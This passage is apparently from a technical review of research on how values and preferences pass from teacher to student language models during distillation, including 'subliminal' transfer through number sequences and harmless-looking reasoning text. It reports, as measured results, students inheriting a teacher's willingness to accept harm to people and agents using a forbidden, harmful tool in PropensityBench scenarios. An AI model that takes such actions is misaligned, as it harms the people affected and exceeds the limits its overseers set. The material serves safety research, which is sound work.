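| 220 million | 47.4 | 51.5 | 57.3 |
| 770 million | 48.4 | 66.6 | 69.8 |
| 3 billion | 52.9 | 70.6 | 71.9 |

The student beat its teacher at every size, and again on the 2020 benchmark. The largest student took 1.3 seconds per query, compared with 112 seconds for its teacher. The results were similar when the models used a conversation to choose films that suited a user's tastes. The 3-billion-parameter student picked the right film 24.9% of the time, compared with 20.0% for its teacher.

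Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to unstable outputs from the teacher, which was not trained specifically for the task. Counting each passage's wins removes some errors within a single query, and training on thousands of queries can remove more. But a student that ranks passages better than its teacher must disagree with it on some pairs, so these results measure how well the student ranks, not how closely it matches the teacher.

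When the teacher is much stronger, the student may do slightly worse. In *Harnessing Pairwise Ranking Prompting Through Sample-Efficient Ranking Distillation*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) distilled Google's PaLM 2-L into three Gemma models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. When the teacher compared passages in pairs, it agreed with human ratings on the order of 87.1% of pairs. Students trained on these verdicts to score passages agreed on 83.2–86.2%, while students trained on the teacher's scores for individual passages agreed on only 74.3–82.1%. The pairwise verdicts therefore contained useful information that the teacher's scores lacked, and the students retained much of it when they converted the verdicts into scores.

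The students did almost as well, at 82.6–85.6%, when Wu and colleagues used a random 2% of the pairs. In theory, leaving out comparisons can completely change what a scoring student learns from a cyclic teacher. The small loss here suggests that cycles barely affected the overall ranking, although a different selection of pairs might have had a larger effect. The students also performed similarly whether they learned from individual verdicts or from each passage's total wins, as the theory of Bradley-Terry training predicts.

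Neither study counted the teacher's cycles or reported how often student and teacher agreed. The studies show that a scoring student can be transitive and accurate, but they don't show which of the teacher's preferences it had to reverse.

### Training on a distribution of preferences

The studies of judges and rankers concern the quality of replies, documents or decisions. Mazeika and colleagues instead trained a model to have different preferences about the world, in an experiment they call utility control. The training targets came from a simulated citizens' assembly. For each pair of outcomes, Llama 3.3 70B voted as six different Americans, whose ages, occupations, incomes and other details were drawn from census data. The share of votes for each outcome was used as a soft label.

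Mazeika and colleagues trained the student, Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,196 comparisons among 373 outcomes. One part of the loss was the cross-entropy between the votes and the student's probabilities for the two options. The other part kept the student's internal features close to their original values on ordinary text, to preserve its general abilities. On another 2,550 comparisons used for testing, the student's agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

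Perfect agreement was probably out of reach because six votes give a noisy result. If 60% of the simulated population prefers an outcome, a majority of six random voters will choose the other outcome 18% of the time, and the vote will tie 28% of the time. Training can average out some of this noise, since each outcome appeared in about 55 training comparisons.

The test pairs were new to the student, but it had seen most or all of the outcomes in other pairs. Its high accuracy therefore suggests that it had learned how the assembly valued each outcome, rather than memorising separate verdicts. A student that assigns such values has transitive preferences. But if its errors were independent, the student could agree with a consistent target on 90.6% of pairs and still have cycles in 8.5% of triples. Mazeika and colleagues did not report how often the votes or the student's preferences formed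 cycles. The votes could well have contained some, because they pooled different people's preferences.

The new preferences influenced the model's open-ended answers slightly less than the old ones did. The model named the option with the highest fitted utility 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards.

This experiment comes close to testing whether a student inherits its teacher's utilities, but the target was the assembly's pooled vote, not the preferences Llama 3.3 expresses as itself. No published study appears to have fitted utilities to a teacher and its student on the same outcomes. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) makes the nearest comparison. It gives both models the same sets of value questions, but reports differences in how often they favour one side, not utilities or cycles. Fitted utilities would show whether the student ranks the outcomes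 in its teacher's order, and the choices that don't fit those utilities would show whether the two models contradict themselves on the same comparisons.

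## Whether values pass to the student through ordinary task data

Student judges and rankers learn from comparisons that explicitly record the teacher's preferences, but most distillation data contain no such record. For example, a developer who wants a small model to solve mathematics problems collects a large model's solutions and has no reason to expect opinions in them. Two experiments from October 2026 tested whether a student picks up its teacher's values from this kind of data.

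### Opinions and task answers

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* first trained Llama 3.1 8B to favor one group's opinions over another's. It used American survey questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, or evangelical Protestants and everyone else. It trained the model on reworded versions of half the questions, varying how often the target answer came from each group. It then chose pairs of the trained models that leaned in opposite directions to serve as teachers.

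An agreement score measures this leaning. For the party questions it is

Agr = n_D / (n_D + n_R)

where n_D is the number of questions on which the model gives the Democrats' most common answer and n_R the number on which it gives the Republicans'. The score ignores answers that match neither group. A model with 60 Democratic answers, 30 Republican answers and 10 others scores 0.67, and a score of 0.5 means that it leans neither way.

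Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets that contain no survey questions: MMLU, GSM8K, and WinoGrande, which asks which of two nouns fits a blank in a sentence. Three smaller models learned to reproduce the answers. Each student of a Democratic-leaning teacher had a counterpart with the same starting weights, trained on a Republican-leaning teacher's answers to the same questions. The preference gap is the difference between the two students' agreement scores. The table gives this gap in percentage points, averaged over all three pairs of groups.

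| Model | Survey questions used to train the teachers | Other survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The gap was positive for each student model, dataset and pair of groups, and for each of five ways of training the teachers. But it was small, averaging about 6% of the teachers' gap on the questions used to train the teachers and 10% on the others. Each set has only 52 to 100 questions, so a gap of 3.6 points amounts to two to four answers. That is too few to establish anything about a single pair of students, so the evidence comes from the averages.

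Distillation changed Qwen a great deal, lowering its accuracy on GSM8K from 69% to 30%, below the teachers' 41%. Weak training therefore doesn't explain why Qwen's gap was the smallest.

The teachers' gap was twice as large on the questions they had trained on as on the others, while the students' gaps were similar on both sets. The students therefore seem to have acquired a general leaning rather than the teachers' answers to particular questions. That leaning could be an opinion or a habit that only looks like one.

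### Option numbers as an alternative explanation

The survey questions and WinoGrande both had numbered options. Training on opinions changed how often the teachers answered "1" on WinoGrande. That answer is correct for 51% of the questions, but the teachers gave it for 13% to 95% of them, and paired teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points.

A habit of favouring one option number can look like an opinion. On 67% of the religion questions used in training, the evangelicals' most common answer had a higher number than the other group's. Consistent with this, teachers that leaned towards evangelicals answered "1" on WinoGrande less often than their counterparts. If every survey question had two options, a student that always chose 2 would agree with evangelicals on 67% of these questions and one that always chose 1 would agree on 33%, a gap of 34 points caused only by the choice of number.

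The students were probably susceptible to this because they started as base models, which have had no training in answering questions in this format. Distillation was therefore their first training in which number to choose. Larger base models from the same families picked the first option on about 95% or more of the survey questions.

The researchers answer that the gap also appeared with the other two datasets. MMLU labels its options with letters, which the teachers chose at similar rates, and for GSM8K the teachers wrote out solutions. So option numbers can't be the whole explanation, but they may account for part of the averages, which pool the three datasets. Transfer was strongest for religion and for teachers trained on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, the same combination that produced the 65-point difference in answering "1". Asking every survey question with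 its options in both orders would largely cancel the effect of a habit of answering "1", so the results would better reflect the student's opinion.

### Accepting or avoiding harm

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, largely avoided this problem by training students only on correct answers. They measured values with *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), which tests how models act as managers. It includes scenarios in which a model must choose between reaching a business goal and avoiding a risk of harm to people. For example, faster routes might halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model chooses the harmless option.

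In a control set, pursuing the goal risks damaging only cheap, replaceable objects, and the score is how often the model pursues it. This identifies models that avoid any damage, even to objects. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, avoided harm to people in 96% of scenarios but pursued the goal in only 13% of the control set.

Tang and Yen trained two copies of Qwen3-32B to complete the same 22 sentences in opposite ways, then used them as teachers. One sentence began "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. The two teachers scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

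Both teachers and the original model then answered science and mathematics questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly, about 6,900, and used one correct response from each version. Every student therefore saw the same questions with correct answers, and the training data differed mainly in the reasoning. The table gives harm avoidance in percent.

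| Model | Before distillation | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' own scores | – | 50.6 | 24.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 |

The two teachers were 31 points apart. Their students were 28 points apart for Qwen2.5, 23 for Granite and 15 for Ministral, which is 48% to 88% of the teachers' gap. Tang and Yen repeated the training twice for Qwen2.5 and Granite with different random seeds. The gap never changed direction, but it averaged 23 points for Qwen2.5 and 20 for Granite over the three runs, so the main results are somewhat high.

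These shares are far larger than the 6–10% in the opinion experiment, and one likely reason is the amount of training text. Students trained on MMLU or WinoGrande saw 5,000 labels, one per question, while Tang and Yen's students learned from almost 4 million tokens of reasoning per teacher. The experiments also used different models and measured different values.

Two of the students, Granite and Ministral, avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than they had before. Distillation from the original teacher had raised their scores much more, by 21 and 11 points. A developer who compared these students only with their starting points would see a small improvement and miss the harm-accepting teacher's influence.

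The effect was weaker when the teachers came from Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters. Its harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions scored 21% and 48%. Their students' scores differed by 14 points for Qwen2.5, 6 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. Ministral comes from the same company as these teachers, so having the same developer doesn't guarantee strong transfer.

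### The tokens on which the teachers diverge

The students' training responses contained no harmful requests or refusals, so Tang and Yen looked for the source of the effect in word choice. They gave both teachers the same text up to each position in a response and recorded each teacher's most likely next token. A divergence token is the most likely next token for the teacher that wrote the response but not for the other teacher.

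About 2% of positions were divergence tokens. The most common were mostly small words, punctuation and formatting, and none of the 40 most common for either teacher related to harm or safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's responses, but never in the other teacher's. A developer who read the data or filtered it for suspicious words would find nothing to remove.

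Tang and Yen then trained new students with the divergence tokens left out of the loss, and others with an equal number of randomly chosen tokens left out for comparison. Leaving out the divergence tokens reduced the gap in harm avoidance by 64% for Granite (from 26.1 to 9.5 points) and by 28% for Qwen2.5 (from 27.1 to 19.6 points). Accuracy on new questions did not change significantly. The Granite result is more convincing, because one ordinary Qwen2.5 run, with nothing left out, had a gap of only 18.7 points.

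Part of the gap survived in both students. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that when Schrodi and colleagues masked divergence tokens in seemingly meaningless data, most of the transfer disappeared. The results may differ because the definition of a divergence token depends only on each teacher's top choice, not on the margin. Suppose one teacher gives a word 60% and its only alternative 40%, while the other gives them 90% and 10%. Both prefer the same word, so it is not a divergence token. But at the temperature of 0.6 that Tang and Yen used to generate responses, the alternative would appear 34% of the time in the first teacher's text and 2.5% of the time in the second's. A student can learn this difference from enough examples.

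Other measurements also suggest that a few tokens carry most of the signal but not all of it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely each token in a text was under prompts that favoured owls and under neutral prompts. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of the total difference.

Paraphrasing didn't remove the effect either. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite the teachers' responses. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often. When Qwen2.5 rewrote the responses, 63–66% of the words at divergence positions were divergence tokens again in the new text, compared with 6–12% of words picked at random.

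Rewriting also introduced its own shifts. Qwen2.5 avoided harm 10 points more often after learning from the original teacher's responses, but 14.5 points less often when Ministral had rewritten them. Any model that handles the training data can therefore influence the student.

Values can pass to the student even when the teacher doesn't write the training text. In an on-policy version with the same questions, the teacher only scored the students' own answers, and the gap in harm avoidance still averaged 7 points for Qwen2.5 and 9 for Granite over three runs. That is less than half the gap from training on the teachers' text, although Tang and Yen did not tune the on-policy training. Granite's accuracy on new questions fell below its starting level in every run, so it picked up the teacher's values without any gain in skill.

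None of these students started from its teacher's weights, so theories of hidden transfer that depend on shared starting weights cannot explain the results. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes this limitation for transfer between different models in general.

### Which values moved

The students inherited both sides of the trade-off that Tang and Yen had targeted. The student that protected people more often also gave up its goal more often to protect objects such as furniture. In the control scenarios, where only objects were at risk, the harm-avoiding teacher pursued its goal 87% of the time and the harm-accepting teacher 98%. Their Qwen2.5 students did so 85% and 95% of the time.

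Refusal of harmful requests didn't follow the same pattern. SORRY-Bench measures how often a model complies with such requests. For Ministral, the student of the harm-accepting teacher complied more often than the student of the harm-avoiding teacher (61% against 55%). The rates were nearly equal for Qwen2.5 (42% and 41%) and Granite (22% and 23%). A second benchmark showed no consistent order either.

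This alone doesn't prove that the students copied only part of their teachers' values. The teachers hardly differed, each complying with 31% of requests, so perfect copies would not have differed either. Comparing the students with their starting points is more informative. Qwen2.5 complied with 34% of requests before distillation and 41–49% afterwards, depending on the teacher. It had moved away from its teachers on what to refuse, even though it had moved towards them on how to weigh harm against a goal.

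Distillation can thus combine values from two sources. In this case, the student's willingness to accept harm came largely from the teacher, while its refusals reflected its own earlier safety training and any effect the new training had on it. The combined values may be inconsistent even if each source is consistent. For example, a model could refuse to explain a dangerous act but choose a comparable one when acting as a manager.

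### Whether the new choices fit together

Neither study tests whether the inherited preferences are transitive. ManagerBench includes two of the three comparisons needed for such a test. It sets the safety of people against a goal, and the goal against objects, but never people against objects. The test would also need the same stakes in all three comparisons.

The scores also can't establish that a student makes the same choices as its teacher, because Tang and Yen compared the models' overall rates rather than their choices in each scenario. The harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm in 56% of scenarios and its Qwen2.5 student in 59%. With those rates, the two could agree on as few as 15% of scenarios, and they would agree on about 51% if their choices were unrelated. The agreement score has the same weakness.

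An average can also hide whether a student switches between two sets of values. When half of Granite's training responses came from the harm-accepting teacher and half from the original one, it avoided harm in 38% of scenarios, between the 28% and 45% it reached when trained on one teacher alone. Granite may have settled on a compromise, or it may have followed one teacher in some scenarios and the other in the rest. Switching between them could produce contradictions that neither teacher had.

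ManagerBench could be used to test one kind of consistency directly. Simhi and colleagues varied both the risk of harm (5% or 15%) and the benefit (10% or 50%). A model that refuses a 5% risk but accepts a 15% risk for the same benefit is inconsistent, like the models in the ladder experiment that sometimes chose a worse version of an outcome more often than a better one. All the tested models avoided harm more often at the higher risk, but this is an average, and individual scenarios could still contain reversals. Comparing teachers and students on this test would show whether distillation adds such reversals.

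Some of Tang and Yen's results bear indirectly on consistency. They tested the on-policy students with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The table gives harm avoidance in percent for the students of the harm-avoiding teacher, averaged over three runs.

| Student | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before distillation | 35 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after distillation | 36 | 17 |
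| Granite 4.1 8B before distillation | 24 | 33 |
| Granite 4.1 8B after distillation | 42 | 52 |

Granite's harm avoidance rose by 18 or 19 points under both kinds of prompt, but the difference between the prompts stayed at about 9 or 10 points. For Qwen2.5, that difference stayed at 18 or 19 points, more than twice the effect of replacing its harm-avoiding teacher with the harm-accepting one. The students' values could change while their sensitivity to the prompt barely changed.

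Another test changed only the name of a tool. PropensityBench gives an agent a permitted tool that keeps failing and a forbidden tool that would work. The forbidden tool's name either reveals the harm or sounds innocuous, but its description states the harmful consequences either way. A consistent agent would use it equally often under either name. Before distillation, Granite used it in 71% of scenarios under the revealing name and 91% under the innocuous one. These rates were 75% and 86% after Granite learned from the harm-accepting teacher, and 68% and 81% after it learned from the harm-avoiding teacher. The gap shrank from 19 points to 12 or 13. Tang and Yen did not run this test on the teachers, so it is unclear whether the students learned the smaller gap from them.

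Further training can change a student's values and its consistency in different directions. Tang and Yen trained the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student on pairs of replies, rewarding the safer reply in each. Its harm avoidance rose from 28% to 66%, still below the 73% that the original teacher's student reached with the same training. On PropensityBench, its use of the forbidden tool fell to 26% when the tool had a revealing name, but only to 70% when the name was innocuous. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the benchmark counts unfinished scenarios as safe and this student left more than half unfinished under the revealing name.

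## Whether preferences pass to the student through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's preference from data that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained a student on the rest without giving it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before training. Solutions to science problems can also carry a teacher's values without mentioning harm, but they are meaningful text, so the teacher's way of thinking could show in them.

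The strength of the effect varies widely. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the original experiments produced it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues produced it in Qwen for more animals. With Qwen's default instructions, a student trained on 10,000 replies by a teacher that loved wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training.

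### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small enough gradient step on the teacher's outputs cannot move a student with the same starting weights away from the teacher. The core of the argument is short. Let d be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J describe how strongly each output on the student's training prompts responds to each weight. If d is small, the teacher's outputs on those prompts differ from the student's by about J·d. One step on the squared error, with step size η, then changes the student's weights by η·Jᵀ·J·d. The product of this change with d is

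d · (η Jᵀ J d) = η |J d|² ≥ 0

The student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, because a square is never negative. The prompts can be about anything, as long as the teacher's training changed its outputs on them.

The result holds when teacher and student start from the same weights, the teacher has moved only a short way from them (one gradient step in the original proof), and the student takes one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this is a local result, so it does not guarantee that later steps keep bringing the student closer to the teacher. The conditions are also sufficient rather than necessary, so the theorem doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights.

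Kitkana and Arora tested what happens over a full training run in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs that its training ignored. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match those three outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the three outputs as well as before.

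A student can move towards its teacher and still rank things differently. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, both initially zero. Its score for owls is the first weight, its score for eagles is twice the second, and its output on a number prompt is the sum of the two weights. A developer trains the teacher to raise its score for owls, which makes its weights 0.2 and 0 and its number output 0.2. A student trained to match that output ends with weights of 0.1 and 0.1. This raises its score for owls to 0.1 but its score for eagles to 0.2, so it ranks eagles first, unlike the teacher. The theorem's guarantee covers only what the teacher's own training loss measures. If the developer had trained the teacher on the choice between owls and eagles, the student's first step could not have shifted that choice towards eagles.

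### A copied direction or a product of the training method

The theorem doesn't explain why some preferences transfer between language models and others don't. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student copies a single direction in the teacher's internal activations. They calculated this direction by averaging the difference between the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal. Steering a model means adding such a direction to its activations, which pushes its behaviour towards the trait.

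When Blank and colleagues kept the instruction but removed the direction while the teacher wrote numbers, nearly all the transfer disappeared. When they dropped the instruction and added the direction, the student still acquired the preference. Undoing the change that training had made along the student's own learned direction removed more than half of the effect. Steering also predicted which preferences would transfer. Steering the original Qwen model toward raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made it name the animal, and none of those preferences passed to a student.

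Nief and colleagues instead trace the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The rank sets how many independent directions the correction can use. The share of answers that mentioned wolves was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, close to where it started. The effect vanished with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They conclude that at some ranks the model matches the teacher's distribution of digits through a solution entangled with the animal, but they leave open why only some training runs produce such a solution.

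In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student shared. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open model available in several versions. For each type of teacher-student pair, they trained many students on number sequences written by the teacher and counted how many favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than any control student did. The control students learned from numbers written by a teacher without the preference.

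| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

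Every count was far higher than chance would produce, so transfer does not require shared starting weights, though they still make a large difference. The gains in the table cover only the students that beat every control, so a typical gain across all students was smaller. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often followed long training that damaged the student's language ability.

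On-policy distillation was less sensitive to the match between models. The students wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. However, these data were partly related to the preference, because the teacher's soft labels included probabilities for animal names. In runs that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer. In a similar test with Pythia-160M as teacher and Pythia-410M as student, almost no transfer remained.

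Blank and colleagues hold that transfer in language models requires an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Both they and Nief and colleagues found no transfer under full fine-tuning. But Tang and colleagues produced transfer in Pythia-160M using full fine-tuning with a non-adaptive optimiser, so neither low-rank training nor an adaptive optimiser is necessary in general. Pythia-160M is over 40 times smaller than the Qwen model and has no chat training, so the negative results may still hold for larger chat models under the settings tested.

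The other conflict is over whether traits transfer between different models. Blank and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to models representing the same trait in different directions. They tested this by checking whether steering one model helped it predict another model's text, rather than by training one model on another's output. That test could easily miss transfer as weak as what Tang and colleagues measured. Tang and Yen's students acquired values from teachers in other model families by training on reasoning about science and mathematics, so richer text seems to carry preferences between models more easily than numbers do.

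The steering and low-rank accounts are mostly compatible, because one describes what the student learns and the other describes the conditions for learning it. Nief and colleagues found that, at ranks below 64, the strongest single direction in the low-rank correction alone reproduced most of the effect.

Transfer can also fail because of how the student was trained rather than because of the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads first) that best explained a set of number sequences. In 18 of 20 runs on the standard Qwen data, the recovered prompt named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also worked on some datasets from which students had learned no preference. Training only the student's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into numbers, brought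 out the preference in some models that had shown no sign of it. One unaffected student is therefore not enough to conclude that the data are free of the teacher's preferences.

### Related preferences rise too

Most of these experiments ask only whether the student adopts the teacher's favourite. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured what happens to the alternatives. They gave each teacher one of 30 favourite colours, trained a student on its output, and calculated for every colour c

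gain(c) = average of log[p_after(c) / p_before(c)]

where p_before and p_after are the student's probabilities of answering c before and after training, and the average runs over ten questions about its favourite colour. They did the same for 30 animals and 30 cities, with several models and kinds of training data. Teacher and student always started from the same model.

In all 30 combinations of model, data and topic, transfer between two options was stronger on average if they belonged to the same group, such as shades of red or cities in one region. In 678 of 900 cases (75%), another option gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 of those, an option from the favourite's own group did.

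The option that gains the most probability doesn't always become the favourite, because options start from different probabilities. Zhao and Zhong therefore also checked the final probabilities of 90 Qwen students trained on numbers. Of these, 71 gave another option a higher probability than the teacher's favourite. One student, whose teacher's favourite of the 30 colours was vermilion, gave scarlet a probability of 83%, red 17% and vermilion 0.001%. Scarlet came first even though red had gained the most. The student had learned that its teacher liked some kind of red, but not that it was vermilion.

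The steering account offers a partial explanation. When Zhao and Zhong added each teacher's direction to the untrained model, the model's preference for related colours also rose. The pattern of these increases correlated at 0.80 with the pattern in the students trained on numbers, after the researchers removed overall differences between teachers and between answers. The direction the student copies may therefore represent a group of related colours more than any single one.

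The pattern became more specific during training. At step 43, the 30 colour students had nearly all changed in the same way, mainly by assigning less probability to blue, which had held 88% before training. The effective rank, a measure of how many independent patterns the changes contained, rose from 1.09 at that point to 4.74 at the end. But becoming more specific did not always bring a student closer to its teacher. In the vermilion student, four shades of red had gained about equally by step 50. Red and scarlet then rose far above the others, and vermilion finished with almost no gain.

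Students also preserved ties poorly. Zhao and Zhong told some teachers to love two colours equally and compared each student with a control student whose teacher loved two unnamed colours. The two colours' gains over the control differed by an average of 3.0 nats when their directions were similar and 5.4 nats when they were opposed. In 58% of the opposed pairs, one colour rose above the control while the other fell below it.

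The percentages are shares among the 30 listed words rather than predictions of what the student would write, since the scores apply only to exact lowercase words and the original model gave "blue" a raw probability of only 0.02%. A rise in a colour's probability also doesn't necessarily mean that the student likes it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that students of a teacher that hated crimson named it as their favourite 3% of the time, compared with 65% for students of a teacher that loved it. But the students of the teacher that hated crimson also gave it a higher log-probability than the original model did, so some of what transfers is the topic itself, whatever the teacher's attitude to it.

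### Preferences in a judge's scores

A student can move towards a judge's preference without seeing any text or token probabilities from the judge. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen students write lists of invented syllables or numbers. For the judge, they used a copy of the student's original model, either instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. The judge scored eight attempts at each prompt by the probability it assigned to them, and training then made the attempts with above-average scores more likely.

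Each run was paired with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. Kim and Choi measured the student's margin between the two animals' names and compared how it changed in the two runs. They excluded two of the 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and animal pair because the students didn't produce enough valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the margin moved towards the judge's animal by more than chance would explain, at a false-discovery rate of 5%.

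The shifts were so small that they could reverse only near-ties. A typical shift changed the relative odds of the two names by about 7%, which would turn a 50–50 preference into 51.7% to 48.3%. The largest would turn it into about 54% to 46%.

The students' answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve combinations, and the students' choice of animal shifted in only two, by less than one percentage point each. The evidence for both shifts is weak given the number of tests, and one was not among the 17 combinations in which the margin had clearly moved. The change in margin could also depend on how the names were written. In one comparison of sloths and lemurs, the overall margin moved towards the judge's animal, but the margin between the lowercase names moved the other way.

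The order of the scores appears to be enough to transfer the preference. In two combinations, Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores with their ranks, and the transfer didn't detectably change. Removing the part of the score on which the two judges differed eliminated the transfer. With judges from the other model family, no combination met the standard for transfer, so matching model families mattered more here than in on-policy distillation.

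Kim and Choi then used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student's preference had clearly moved in six of twelve combinations, but in two of these it had moved away from the judge's. So a judge's hidden preference can influence a student without the student coming to share it.

### From one favourite to a consistent ranking

These studies establish that the content of a preference can pass through unrelated data, but a student could adopt its teacher's favourite and keep its own order for everything else. Thirty colours form 435 pairs, and any one favourite appears in only 29 of them, so an experiment that tracks only the favourite does not measure the other 406 (93%).

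Zhao and Zhong's results cover all 30 colours and give reason to doubt that even the top of the preference order is preserved. But they compare each student with the original model, not with its teacher's full ranking. They also can't reveal preference cycles, because each question gives one set of probabilities for all the colours. Testing transitivity would require asking teacher and student about the colours in pairs, which takes 870 prompts per model if each pair appears in both orders.

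Nief and colleagues did find a different kind of large inconsistency, in which the student's preference depended on the system prompt. They trained a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt introduced it as Qwen. In the reverse experiment, the size of the drop depended on the rank. A student trained under the Qwen prompt at rank 32 mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt and 19.9% under the ChatGPT prompt, but at rank 8 the figures were 20.8% and 18.8%. The assistant's name is irrelevant to which animal is best, yet a student that acquires a preference this way may hold it only in the context where it was trained.
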